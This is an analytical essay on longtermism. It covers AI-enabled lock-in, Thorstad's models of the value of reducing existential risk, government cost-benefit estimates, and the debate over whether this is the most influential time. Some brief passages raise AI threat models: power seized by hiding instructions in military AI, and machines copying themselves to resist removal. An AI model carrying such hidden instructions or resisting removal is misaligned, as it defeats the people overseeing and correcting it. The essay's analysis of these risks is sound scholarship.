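If the regime had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten, which would take a little over 10,000 years. To last indefinitely, it would have to become safer at each stage. If its chance of failing halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of never failing would be about 81%. Its hold on power would therefore still have to be growing more secure after thousands of years, which no government has managed.

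MacAskill expects technology to provide this extra security, partly by removing death. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also choose the values of the next generation, and a dictator whose subjects were born loyal would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might design new minds to share the moral views of the day. MacAskill worries that this could end moral progress, if progress depends on new people growing up with different ideas.

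People might also learn to edit their own minds. A zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence, and social pressure could lead many others to do something similar. Inventions have also often upset the existing order, but that would stop once people had discovered nearly everything there was to discover.

Each of these possibilities would remove something that caused change in the past, but some are much further from present technology than others. Copying a digital mind is easy once someone has built it. Uploading a human mind or editing beliefs precisely would require an understanding of the brain that nobody has, so MacAskill's timetable depends on AI first causing an explosion of scientific progress.

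### Concentrated power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and they can desert him. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could end this dependence. If machines that obeyed one person ran the army and the bureaucracy, that person could ignore everyone else. Someone could also seize power by hiding instructions in military AI, and a leading company might be able to build its own automated army.

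One country might also outgrow the rest. If two economies follow the same path of ordinary exponential growth a few years apart, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio increases. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an economy's size at time *t* is e to the power *t*². A country one unit of time ahead is about 20 times as large as its rival when *t* is 1 and about 150 times as large when *t* is 2. The example assumes that growth keeps accelerating and that the rival cannot catch up by copying the leader's technology.

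Concentrated power is not necessarily permanent. A world dictator could hand power back or reconsider his aims. MacAskill thinks a dictator is less likely to do so than an ordinary person would be, because a dictator need never hear an opposing argument, and because people who win absolute power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. Whatever a ruler values, staying in power helps him protect it, and a ruler who expected to live for ever would also have a selfish reason to stay.

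### Claims in space and rules for digital beings

Ownership of resources in space could also make an early advantage permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* puts the energy available in the solar system at about a billion times what reaches the Earth as sunlight. A country or company that claimed much of it first could come to dominate the others without fighting them. Expansion beyond the solar system might follow quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. Each probe could carry the machinery to start a settlement.

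Such claims would last only if settled star systems were easier to defend than to attack. The distances are enormous, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that defenders could surround their system with dust, which would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. If so, whoever was strongest when settlement began, or richest if governments auctioned the stars, might keep their share for good. But castles and trenches also favoured defenders until someone found a way past them, and nobody knows which weapons might exist in ten thousand years. Hanson adds that any power on Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which would still be long enough for the argument.

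Founding rules for digital beings might be just as hard to undo. If software can think and feel, governments will have to decide whether it can own property, refuse work or vote. If each copy had a vote, whichever being copied itself fastest would win elections. If digital beings had no rights, their owners could treat them as badly as factory farms treat chickens, and could train them to say they didn't mind. Human societies have reversed unjust laws partly because the victims protested, which beings designed to approve of their position would never do.

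In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that a few people at each of a handful of companies now decide the character of AI systems that advise millions. He thinks their choices could set precedents for superintelligence. For now, though, a company can change a model's character in the next version, so those precedents are easy to reverse.

### Surviving and flourishing

Longtermists could concentrate on survival if preventing extinction were the only lasting effect people could have. MacAskill contrasts *surviving* with *flourishing*, by which he means how good the future is if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future if it survives would be only 10% as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while making the future twice as good if humanity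 survives would raise it to 16%.

The comparison depends on the 10% figure. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the true figure could be low because the best future is a narrow target that people would reach only if they aimed at it. A rich and peaceful civilisation might still mistreat digital beings or waste most of the resources in space because of a moral error nobody noticed. If most prosperous futures would be nearly as good as the best, there is less to gain beyond survival.

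This distinction widens the stakes, because the period could be decisive even if extinction were very unlikely. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Most of that third comes from things other than extinction or AI takeover. On his estimate, about two-thirds will still remain in 2100, so this would be an extraordinary century, but much would still be decided later.

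### What history suggests

People have often tried to make their rule or beliefs permanent. Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, urged his king to conquer the rival states because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill quotes the remark as an example of people exaggerating the importance of their own time. The conquest succeeded, but the dynasty collapsed soon afterwards, and later attempts at permanence were little more successful.

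| Attempt | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Qin rule over a united China, from 221 BC | About 15 years | Revolts after the first emperor died |
| Mary I's return of England to Catholicism, from 1553 | About 5 years | Her death and a Protestant successor |
| Hitler's dictatorship, from 1933 | 12 years | Foreign armies |
| Stalin's rule, from the 1920s | About 25 years | His death, after which his successors denounced him |
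| Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia, from 1975 | Under 4 years | A Vietnamese invasion |

A ruler's death or a foreign army contributed to every one of these failures. That gives some support to those who expect lock-in, since AI might remove the first cause and a hegemon would not face the second. It also shows that their case depends heavily on both claims being true.

Some things did last. China had emperors, with interruptions, until 1912, long after the Qin dynasty fell. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, the modern state still owes much of its power to that land, despite revolutions that replaced its rulers and their ideology. The Russian example is the best historical support for the worry about space, because it suggests that the power gained by seizing resources can outlast the beliefs of whoever seized them.

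Some acts of destruction have also had lasting effects. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their religion had vanished from Europe. But the Church was less able to preserve its own position, and it lost much of Europe to the Reformation two centuries later.

People's values can change while they keep the same scripture or constitution. Educated Europeans in 1600 thought slavery was natural and approved of violence against heretics, and they found support for both in scripture. Many Christians now reject both but still revere the same texts. The US Constitution has lasted for more than two centuries, through 27 amendments and a civil war. MacAskill suggests that its framers might have shaped the very long run, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence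 and builds liberal values into the institutions that follow. In that case, lock-in could preserve values that have already changed a good deal.

Schliesser thinks MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a time of competing philosophies that gave way to a much more rigid culture. Schliesser replies that historians also call this era the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helped keep its ideas diverse. He adds that technology need not make values more uniform, since writing preserved old ideas but also let people express many more new ones. His argument is a strong objection to the claim that AI automatically leads to lock-in, but it is consistent with MacAskill's view that concentrated power is dangerous.

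Preventing lock-in may require power. MacAskill has suggested international norms or laws to stop any single country from becoming too populous, and he calls it a paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of such measures, because an authority strong enough to restrain every nation could impose its own values on them. According to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him in February 2026, MacAskill now argues against fixing today's best guesses about the ideal future, and thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single country or company to do so. Hanson's concern would still apply to a coalition, though less strongly, because it would have to stop others from competing with it.

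### Karnofsky's reply

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls his original treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He accepts Hanson's point that competition between societies could continue, and thinks technology is less likely to remove competition than any other source of change. Competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries, if the great powers divided the galaxy between them, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend.

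If competition continued, he thinks the result might still be predictable. The hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings would spread until they filled most of the galaxy, and might do little except strive for more resources. He distinguishes three long-run futures. Governments might lock in whatever they like, competition might select the most aggressive beings, or the world might stay open to change, perhaps because people had taken steps to keep it open. He argues that if this century determines which of these happens, it could be the most important century of all, even if the world stays open to change.

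The weakness of this reply is that an open future might not stay open. Karnofsky himself points out that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. If the chance were 1% per century, lock-in would be about 63% likely within 10,000 years. This is a good argument that lock-in will happen eventually, but it also suggests lock-in could happen long after 2100. This century would decide the outcome only if it produced lock-in or almost permanent safeguards against it.

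### Which kinds of permanence are certain?

Only extinction is certain to be permanent for humanity, although something else might one day take our place. Permanent loss of control to machines is plausible, because they could copy themselves and resist removal. A regime with loyal AI could also plausibly last for centuries, since it would no longer depend on human soldiers or, eventually, on a mortal ruler. These possibilities require AI well beyond today's, but not new discoveries about the brain or travel between stars.

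Regimes that last for millions of years are much more speculative, as are unbreakable treaties, everlasting property rights in other star systems and populations designed to be loyal. In 2020 MacAskill objected that the case for lock-in rested on informal arguments, without data or well-understood mechanisms. His Forethought essay describes possible mechanisms in some detail, but nobody has tested whether any would work for even a hundred years.

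## Does a high risk today make today's choices worth more?

Most people who call this the decisive period also think it is dangerous, and they take the danger as a reason to act. Thorstad thinks high risk often weakens the case for acting. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that if the risk of extinction is high in every century, reducing it this century does surprisingly little for the long-run future, unless the risk soon falls to almost nothing and stays there. He accepts the usual longtermist assumptions about value, including that it is good for more happy people to exist, so longtermists can't reject his result by appealing to their ethics.

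### If the danger never ends

Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

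At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century, and at 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings v for this century plus a future worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which together come to v ÷ r. The gain is

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = fv

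The level of risk cancels out. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth removes two percentage points and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If the risk is 2%, the same cut removes only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.1v. When the risk is high, the same proportional cut removes more of it, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards even if it survives this century.

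Halving a small risk may be harder or easier than halving a large one, so we could compare reductions in percentage points instead. By that measure, reducing the risk is worth less when the risk is high. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%.

A tenth of a century's value is still a great deal of good. If a century holds ten billion lives, 0.1v is a billion lives. Thorstad is disputing the stronger claim that work on existential risk has astronomical value, so that even a minute reduction outweighs almost anything else. In this model, lowering the century's risk by a trillionth of its level does as much good as saving a hundredth of one life, and helping a few people out of poverty could easily do more.

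Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people could live in them and have better lives. Thorstad calculates what the same 10% cut would be worth if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, its square or its cube.

| Value of a century | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Grows with time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
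| Grows with time squared | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Grows with time cubed | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes the cut more valuable in every column, most of all where the risk is low. Growth would be roughly cubic if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts that it will be, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

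His table leaves out a sudden jump, which is what many people expect from AI. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) discusses an estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that the solar system could support about 10¹⁹ lives per century, a billion times as many as the Earth. If people or digital minds filled it by the end of this century, a permanent 20% risk would still leave about 4 × 10¹⁹ lives to expect after that, and a 10% cut in this century's risk would save about 8 × 10¹⁷ of them. Thorstad's modest figures therefore depend on slow growth as well as constant risk.

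Even a lasting reduction in risk may add little value if the risk starts high. Suppose every century has the same value, v, and a 20% risk. Cutting the risk by 10% in *every* future century, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of v, while cutting it by 90%, to 2%, is worth 45v.

### If the danger is short

Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk might be 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. The chance of surviving both dangerous centuries is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of surviving both to 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6%.

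The gain is only 1.6 percentage points, but it is a gain in the chance of reaching a very long future. At 0.01% per century, civilisation would last 10,000 centuries on average, and its future would be worth 9,999v. Multiplying that by 0.016 gives about 160v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays at 20%. For a dangerous period of N centuries and a later risk of *s*, the general formula is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s) ÷ s

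The first part is the benefit within the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. Nearly all of the 160v comes from the second part. Thorstad gives these values for a 10% cut when the risk starts at 20%:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

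Even a fall in risk from 20% to 1% makes the cut worth only 1.6v in this model, because a civilisation facing a 1% risk lasts 100 centuries on average. How long the danger lasts matters as much as how far the risk falls. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a lot to survive Saturday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do that day, so they might as well enjoy it.

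If the danger is short, a higher risk generally does make reducing it more valuable, as most people would expect. In the example with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 20v if the present risk is 2%, 160v if it is 20% and 250v if it is 50%. Above 50% the value falls, because humanity would probably not survive the second century. If all the danger is in this century, the value of the cut keeps rising with the risk. Many people who worry about AI expect the worst of the danger within decades, so they can consistently say that a higher risk makes their work more important. But they need a reason to think that the risk will then fall and stay low.

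In a blog post also called *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad suggests that without such a reason, many people have been supporting their opponents' position, because warning of high risk weakens the case that reducing it has astronomical value, and calling the warnings alarmist strengthens that case.

### Wisdom and other planets

If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future more dangerous. Risk would have to fall 2,000-fold to go from 20% to 0.01%.

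Sagan and Ord hope that wisdom will catch up with power. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still young and could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither of them explains how this would reduce the risk so much or so soon. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's people became united with the rest and began to act for everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, and so at most 20 times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe. As for patience, some governments have appointed commissioners for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

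The comparison with unity is rough, because a government that cared 20 times as much about safety might reduce the risk by more or less than a factor of 20. Thorstad's complaint about the missing mechanism is more serious, because people could become considerably wiser and still face a risk of 1% per century.

Other people expect settlements in space to make humanity safe. The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks they are humanity's only realistic way to survive in the long term. Settling a second planet would help against asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the risk from all natural hazards over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all dangers together. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements many light years apart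 would be safer, since a disaster in one might take years to reach another, but he expects building them to take many millennia.

AI could bring that date much closer if it speeds up technology as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. But a hostile AI could use the same fast probes as the settlers. Distance protects better against a virus than against an enemy that can travel, so space settlement helps least against AI, which accounts for most of Ord's estimate.

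### Can a richer world buy safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, proposed an economic reason why the risk would fall. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption does less for them, and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety. Some economists have described a similar pattern in pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air. They call this a Kuznets curve.

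In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk at any time is proportional to

C^ε ÷ H^β

where C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. Suppose both exponents are 1, the economy becomes four times as large, and the share of it devoted to safety rises from 5% to 20%. Consumption grows about 3.4-fold and safety output 16-fold, so the risk falls by almost 80%. If the share had stayed at 5%, both would have grown fourfold and the risk would not have changed.

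If the risk keeps falling fast enough, humanity can have a real chance of surviving indefinitely. For example, if the risk were 20% in the first century and halved each century after that, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 65%. However, Aschenbrenner himself warned that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy brings much more risk and research soon yields less and less.

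Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that halting technological progress is not safe once a dangerous technology exists. Progress can bring solutions sooner, and the wealth it creates makes people more willing to pay for them. They find that total risk is usually lowest at a rate of progress above zero, which may be high. Below that rate, faster progress involves no trade-off between consumption and safety.

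Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but raises several objections. Consumption is a plausible cause of climate change, whereas the risks from AI and engineered viruses come from technology itself. Technology that protects us can also be dangerous. A system that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, and Ord thinks that developing one might do more harm than good. Finally, the model describes what a society *should* spend on safety, but each country has a reason to let others pay because safety benefits them all.

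A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original paper, gives another reason for doubt. Countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and they can be just as afraid when they are rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a problem specific to AI, which is that if people lock in the values of a powerful system before they recognise how growth adds to the risk, the mistake may go uncorrected.

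Timing is a further difficulty, because in the original model the risk may rise for several centuries before it falls. If the danger lasted ten centuries instead of two, the 10% cut in Thorstad's table would be worth 27v instead of 160v. People also have to make choices about the first superintelligence long before such a gradual process could make them safe.

### Could aligned AI end the danger?

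Thorstad sets aside, in a footnote, the argument that a superintelligence with good goals might take control of civilisation and manage every other risk. He says the issues are too complicated to settle in the same paper. He therefore concludes only that the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak.

Some of the danger from AI may also come only once. In a January 2025 presentation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish *state risk* from *transition risk*. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in some condition, such as having nuclear weapons ready to launch, while a transition risk arises when they move from one condition to another. The first superintelligence could be a transition risk. If it turned out well, it could help stop anyone from building a hostile one, and humanity would not have to face the same risk every century.

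The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *x risk agnosticism*, imagines a benevolent AI that watches everyone and stops threats far more reliably than human police can. He adds that people would need strong liberal protections against abuse of that power. According to Chappell, Thorstad has called the idea that superintelligence might greatly improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive", a reaction Chappell considers a failure of imagination.

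AI is the only one of these proposals that could plausibly reduce the risk very sharply within a century or two. It could detect a virus or a secret weapons programme quickly, and copies of it could keep enforcing the same rules for a very long time. But people would first have to make it trustworthy, which nobody yet knows how to do. An authority that could hold the risk at 0.01% for thousands of centuries would also be impossible to remove. If its values were bad, humanity would survive but lose most of what made survival worthwhile. Thorstad's models count only extinction, so they leave out this loss.

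### How likely does a safe future have to be?

Thorstad wrote in an early version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that the hypothesis is "probably false". Chappell replies that this is not enough, because expected value also depends on unlikely outcomes, and a 1% chance of enormous stakes can outweigh everything else.

The numbers above support him. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. The 10% cut is then worth 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v, which is 17 times what Thorstad's simple model implies. The safe future would contribute more than half of the value if its probability were above about one in 1,600.

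However, uncertainty about the risk doesn't always make cutting it more valuable. Someone might think that the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. They should expect the future to be worth about 5,000v, but a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth 0.1v to them, because it is worth 0.1v in both cases. The cut is worth much more only if the world is dangerous now *and* safe later.

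Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that people can't just assign a 1% probability to a claim because it would matter if it were true. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and which nobody should give even a tiny fraction of 1%. The versions of the time of perils that yield the largest values combine several strong claims: that risk is startlingly high now, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He also warns that longtermists can't use the same reply against every objection. If doubts about the future, population and ethics each divide the value of their work by 100, together they divide it by a million.

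In comments on the post, Chappell says that reasonable people can disagree about what is implausible before they see any evidence, so Thorstad can't put the whole burden of proof on the other side. Another commenter, David Mathers, points out that people want to survive and are likely to keep working towards it, whereas hardly anyone is working towards compulsory carols.

I find no good basis in this exchange for a precise probability, but one in 1,600 is a low threshold. Someone who puts the chance below that has to be almost certain that nothing, including AI and wealth, will make humanity safe. The larger claims are much easier to doubt. At 1.7v, a 10% cut in risk is very valuable but not astronomically so. Astronomical figures also require assuming either a much lower later risk or enormous growth.

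### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

Thorstad finds three common mistakes in calculations of the value of reducing existential risk. One is confusing the risk over all future time with the risk in a single century. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million. Thorstad thinks people today have little control over risks so far ahead. His criticism is weaker if a time of perils is coming to an end, because one generation could then slightly raise the chance that humanity survives that long.

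Another mistake is to consider one danger and ignore the rest. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the effect of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, this saves a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

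People also confuse how many lives a place could support with how many it will. MacAskill pictured humanity's future as five million stick figures, each representing ten billion people. If birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, as some demographers project, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, enough for two or three figures. This is a useful warning about projections for biological humans, but it has less force against people who expect AI to bring digital minds, because the makers of those minds could copy them or design them to multiply. Thorstad acknowledges this and says it may make digital minds more important to longtermists than human ones.

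### What is safety worth to people alive today?

These calculations matter little to someone who cares only about the people alive now. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, whether the risk falls from 20% to 19% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk does make the same proportional cut more valuable. Reducing the risk by a tenth raises the expected number of lives saved to 160 million if the risk starts at 20%, but saves only 16 million if it starts at 2%.

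Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's method to disasters that kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

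They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new viruses, nuclear agreements and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

- A catastrophe that killed five billion of nine billion people would kill each American with a probability of 5/9, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
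- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

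The weak point is the estimated reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points, which is their own judgement. But on their cautious assumptions, the programme would still break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.062 points. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same cautious method, the AI spending would break even if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000.

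A donor can save lives more cheaply than a government department can, so the comparison is closer. In a passage Thorstad quotes, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI at no less than one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending would save 80,000 living people in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bed nets can save a life for about $5,000. If we also count future lives in Thorstad's simple model, with a constant 20% risk and ten billion lives per century, the cost per life falls to about $2,000. Counting future lives can therefore change which option looks better, even if the future is probably short.

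Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the loss of future generations counted as an overwhelming disaster, a government could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley think policies that pass the ordinary test would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

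The two approaches could still lead to sharply different conclusions about slowing AI down. Very cautious regulation might delay cures for diseases that will otherwise kill many people alive today. Someone who counts only people alive today has to weigh those deaths against the risk that a delay would remove. For a longtermist who expects a safe future lasting thousands of centuries, a ten-year delay is a very small loss.

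## Is it too improbable that we live at the decisive time?

A longtermist has most reason to hurry if people today have an exceptional chance to affect the future. In 2020 MacAskill argued that this is very unlikely, whatever the details of AI or any other technology. If civilisation lasts, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after us, and only a few people can be the most influential. Believing you are one of them is like believing you have won an enormous lottery, and requires strong evidence.

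### A random person among everyone who will ever live

The argument starts with a rule for choosing a prior, the probability you give a claim before you weigh the particular evidence for it. Under this rule, which Bostrom calls the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the whole population. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so if you knew only that you lived there, you would put your chance of being one of its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill applies the same rule to influence.

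Here the population includes everyone still to come. If people settled just 0.1% of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, and each settlement had as many people as MacAskill expects on Earth, there would be a trillion trillion of them. The chance of being among the million most influential would then be

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 1 in 10¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. That is about the chance of getting a royal flush from a well-shuffled pack three times in a row. Even if only 100 trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

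Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. The strength of evidence is its *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. You multiply your prior odds by this factor to get your new odds. A probability of 1 in 100 million means odds of 1 to 99,999,999, and a probability of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9. Moving from the first to the second takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million.

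To see why the factor must be so large, suppose exactly one of 100 million people is highly influential, and that person is sure to find convincing evidence of it. If you find such evidence, you have at least a one-in-ten chance of being that person only if no more than nine others have found equally convincing but misleading evidence.

A clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians treat a factor of 100 as decisive. The arguments for a time of perils or for lock-in are informal and mostly concern technology that nobody has built. MacAskill saw no reason to give them much more weight than one good trial, let alone three million times more.

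### Why the claim looks suspicious

Improbable things happen constantly. A shuffled pack of cards can come out in about 10⁶⁸ orders, yet when someone deals the cards face up, you rightly believe what you see. But if they came out in perfect order, from the two of clubs to the ace of spades, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them, because that explanation is plausible and would make the perfect order likely.

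MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is like the perfect order because it has the rival explanation that we have reasoned badly, as people often do about the importance of their own time. Current events are vivid to us, while we take past upheavals for granted and can't picture future ones. His example is Li Si, who called his own time "one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was arguing for a war, so he had a motive to exaggerate. MacAskill suspects a similar motive in people who want the world to do more to prevent extinction, including himself.

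In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill makes a rough estimate by supposing that people in just one of the past 100 centuries had evidence as good as ours that they were living at the hinge. He considers this a conservative guess, given the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. If false alarms are that common, the Bayes factor is at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

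People have also made the opposite mistake of thinking their own time was ordinary. A reader of the post pointed out that the Roman poet Lucretius and, much later, Isaac Newton both noticed how many arts and inventions were recent. Both concluded that their own age wasn't special and that humanity hadn't existed for long. Newton died a few decades before the Industrial Revolution. MacAskill correctly replied that such mistakes don't make any particular claim to live at a special time more likely to be right.

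However, the 1% figure depends on what counts as equally good evidence. False alarms have been common if a sense that great events are under way is enough, but no earlier century had machines that did a growing share of the research needed to build better machines. This difference only partly supports the believers' case, because every age has something new. Someone in 1450 could have said that no earlier century in Europe had the printing press.

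### Must the future be vast?

Mogensen replied in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. MacAskill's calculation assumes that a vast number of people will live after us, but Mogensen's version of the claim requires only that the *expected* number be astronomical.

Let N be the number of people to come, in millions. For each possible N, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/N. The prior is the average of these chances, weighted by how likely each N is. Dividing 1 by the average value of N is a mistake, because the result can be far smaller than the prior.

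Suppose, for example, that N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000. The average of N is about 500,000, almost all of which comes from the larger population, and 1 divided by that is 0.000002. The average of 1/N is about 0.05, which is 25,000 times larger, because almost all of it comes from the smaller population.

Mogensen applies this to the real case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, N is 7,700, and your chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is 1 in 7,700. This possibility alone contributes

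0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

to the prior, and all the longer futures can only add to it. The result is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

MacAskill could try to lower the figure by counting past people too. At least 100 billion people have lived, so a random person's chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that past people can't receive our resources, and that MacAskill himself argues that people today are more influential than anyone before them.

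William Kiely had made a similar point in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, using centuries instead of people. If humanity dies out this century, this is the most influential century of those that remain. The prior for that claim therefore can't be lower than the chance of extinction this century. If the risk is 1% in every century, the expected number of remaining centuries, N, is about 100, but the average of 1/N is about 4.7%.

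MacAskill admitted to Kiely that he had "messed up" the averaging, but he restated the argument. He said that being the most influential person matters far less in a short future than in a long one, so longtermists should consider only long futures, where the chance of being that person is still tiny. Kiely replied that some futures may be short only because people failed to prevent a disaster. Those people had the power to bring about a vast future, but MacAskill's restriction leaves them out.

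Kiely is right about this, because someone deciding whether to work on a danger doesn't yet know whether the future will be long or short. But Mogensen's figure is not evidence for the hinge claim, because nearly all of that probability may come from the possibility that humanity dies out soon, including cases in which nobody could have prevented it. Raising the probability from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 would still take a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is a lot of evidence but no longer an astronomical amount.

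### Do early people have more influence?

Ord also objected to the prior, arguing in the comments on the 2019 post that it should favour early times because extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once. Suppose that every century carries a 10% chance of such an event if it hasn't happened already. The chance that it happens in a given century then falls from 10% for the first to 9% for the second and 8.1% for the third, because it may already have happened.

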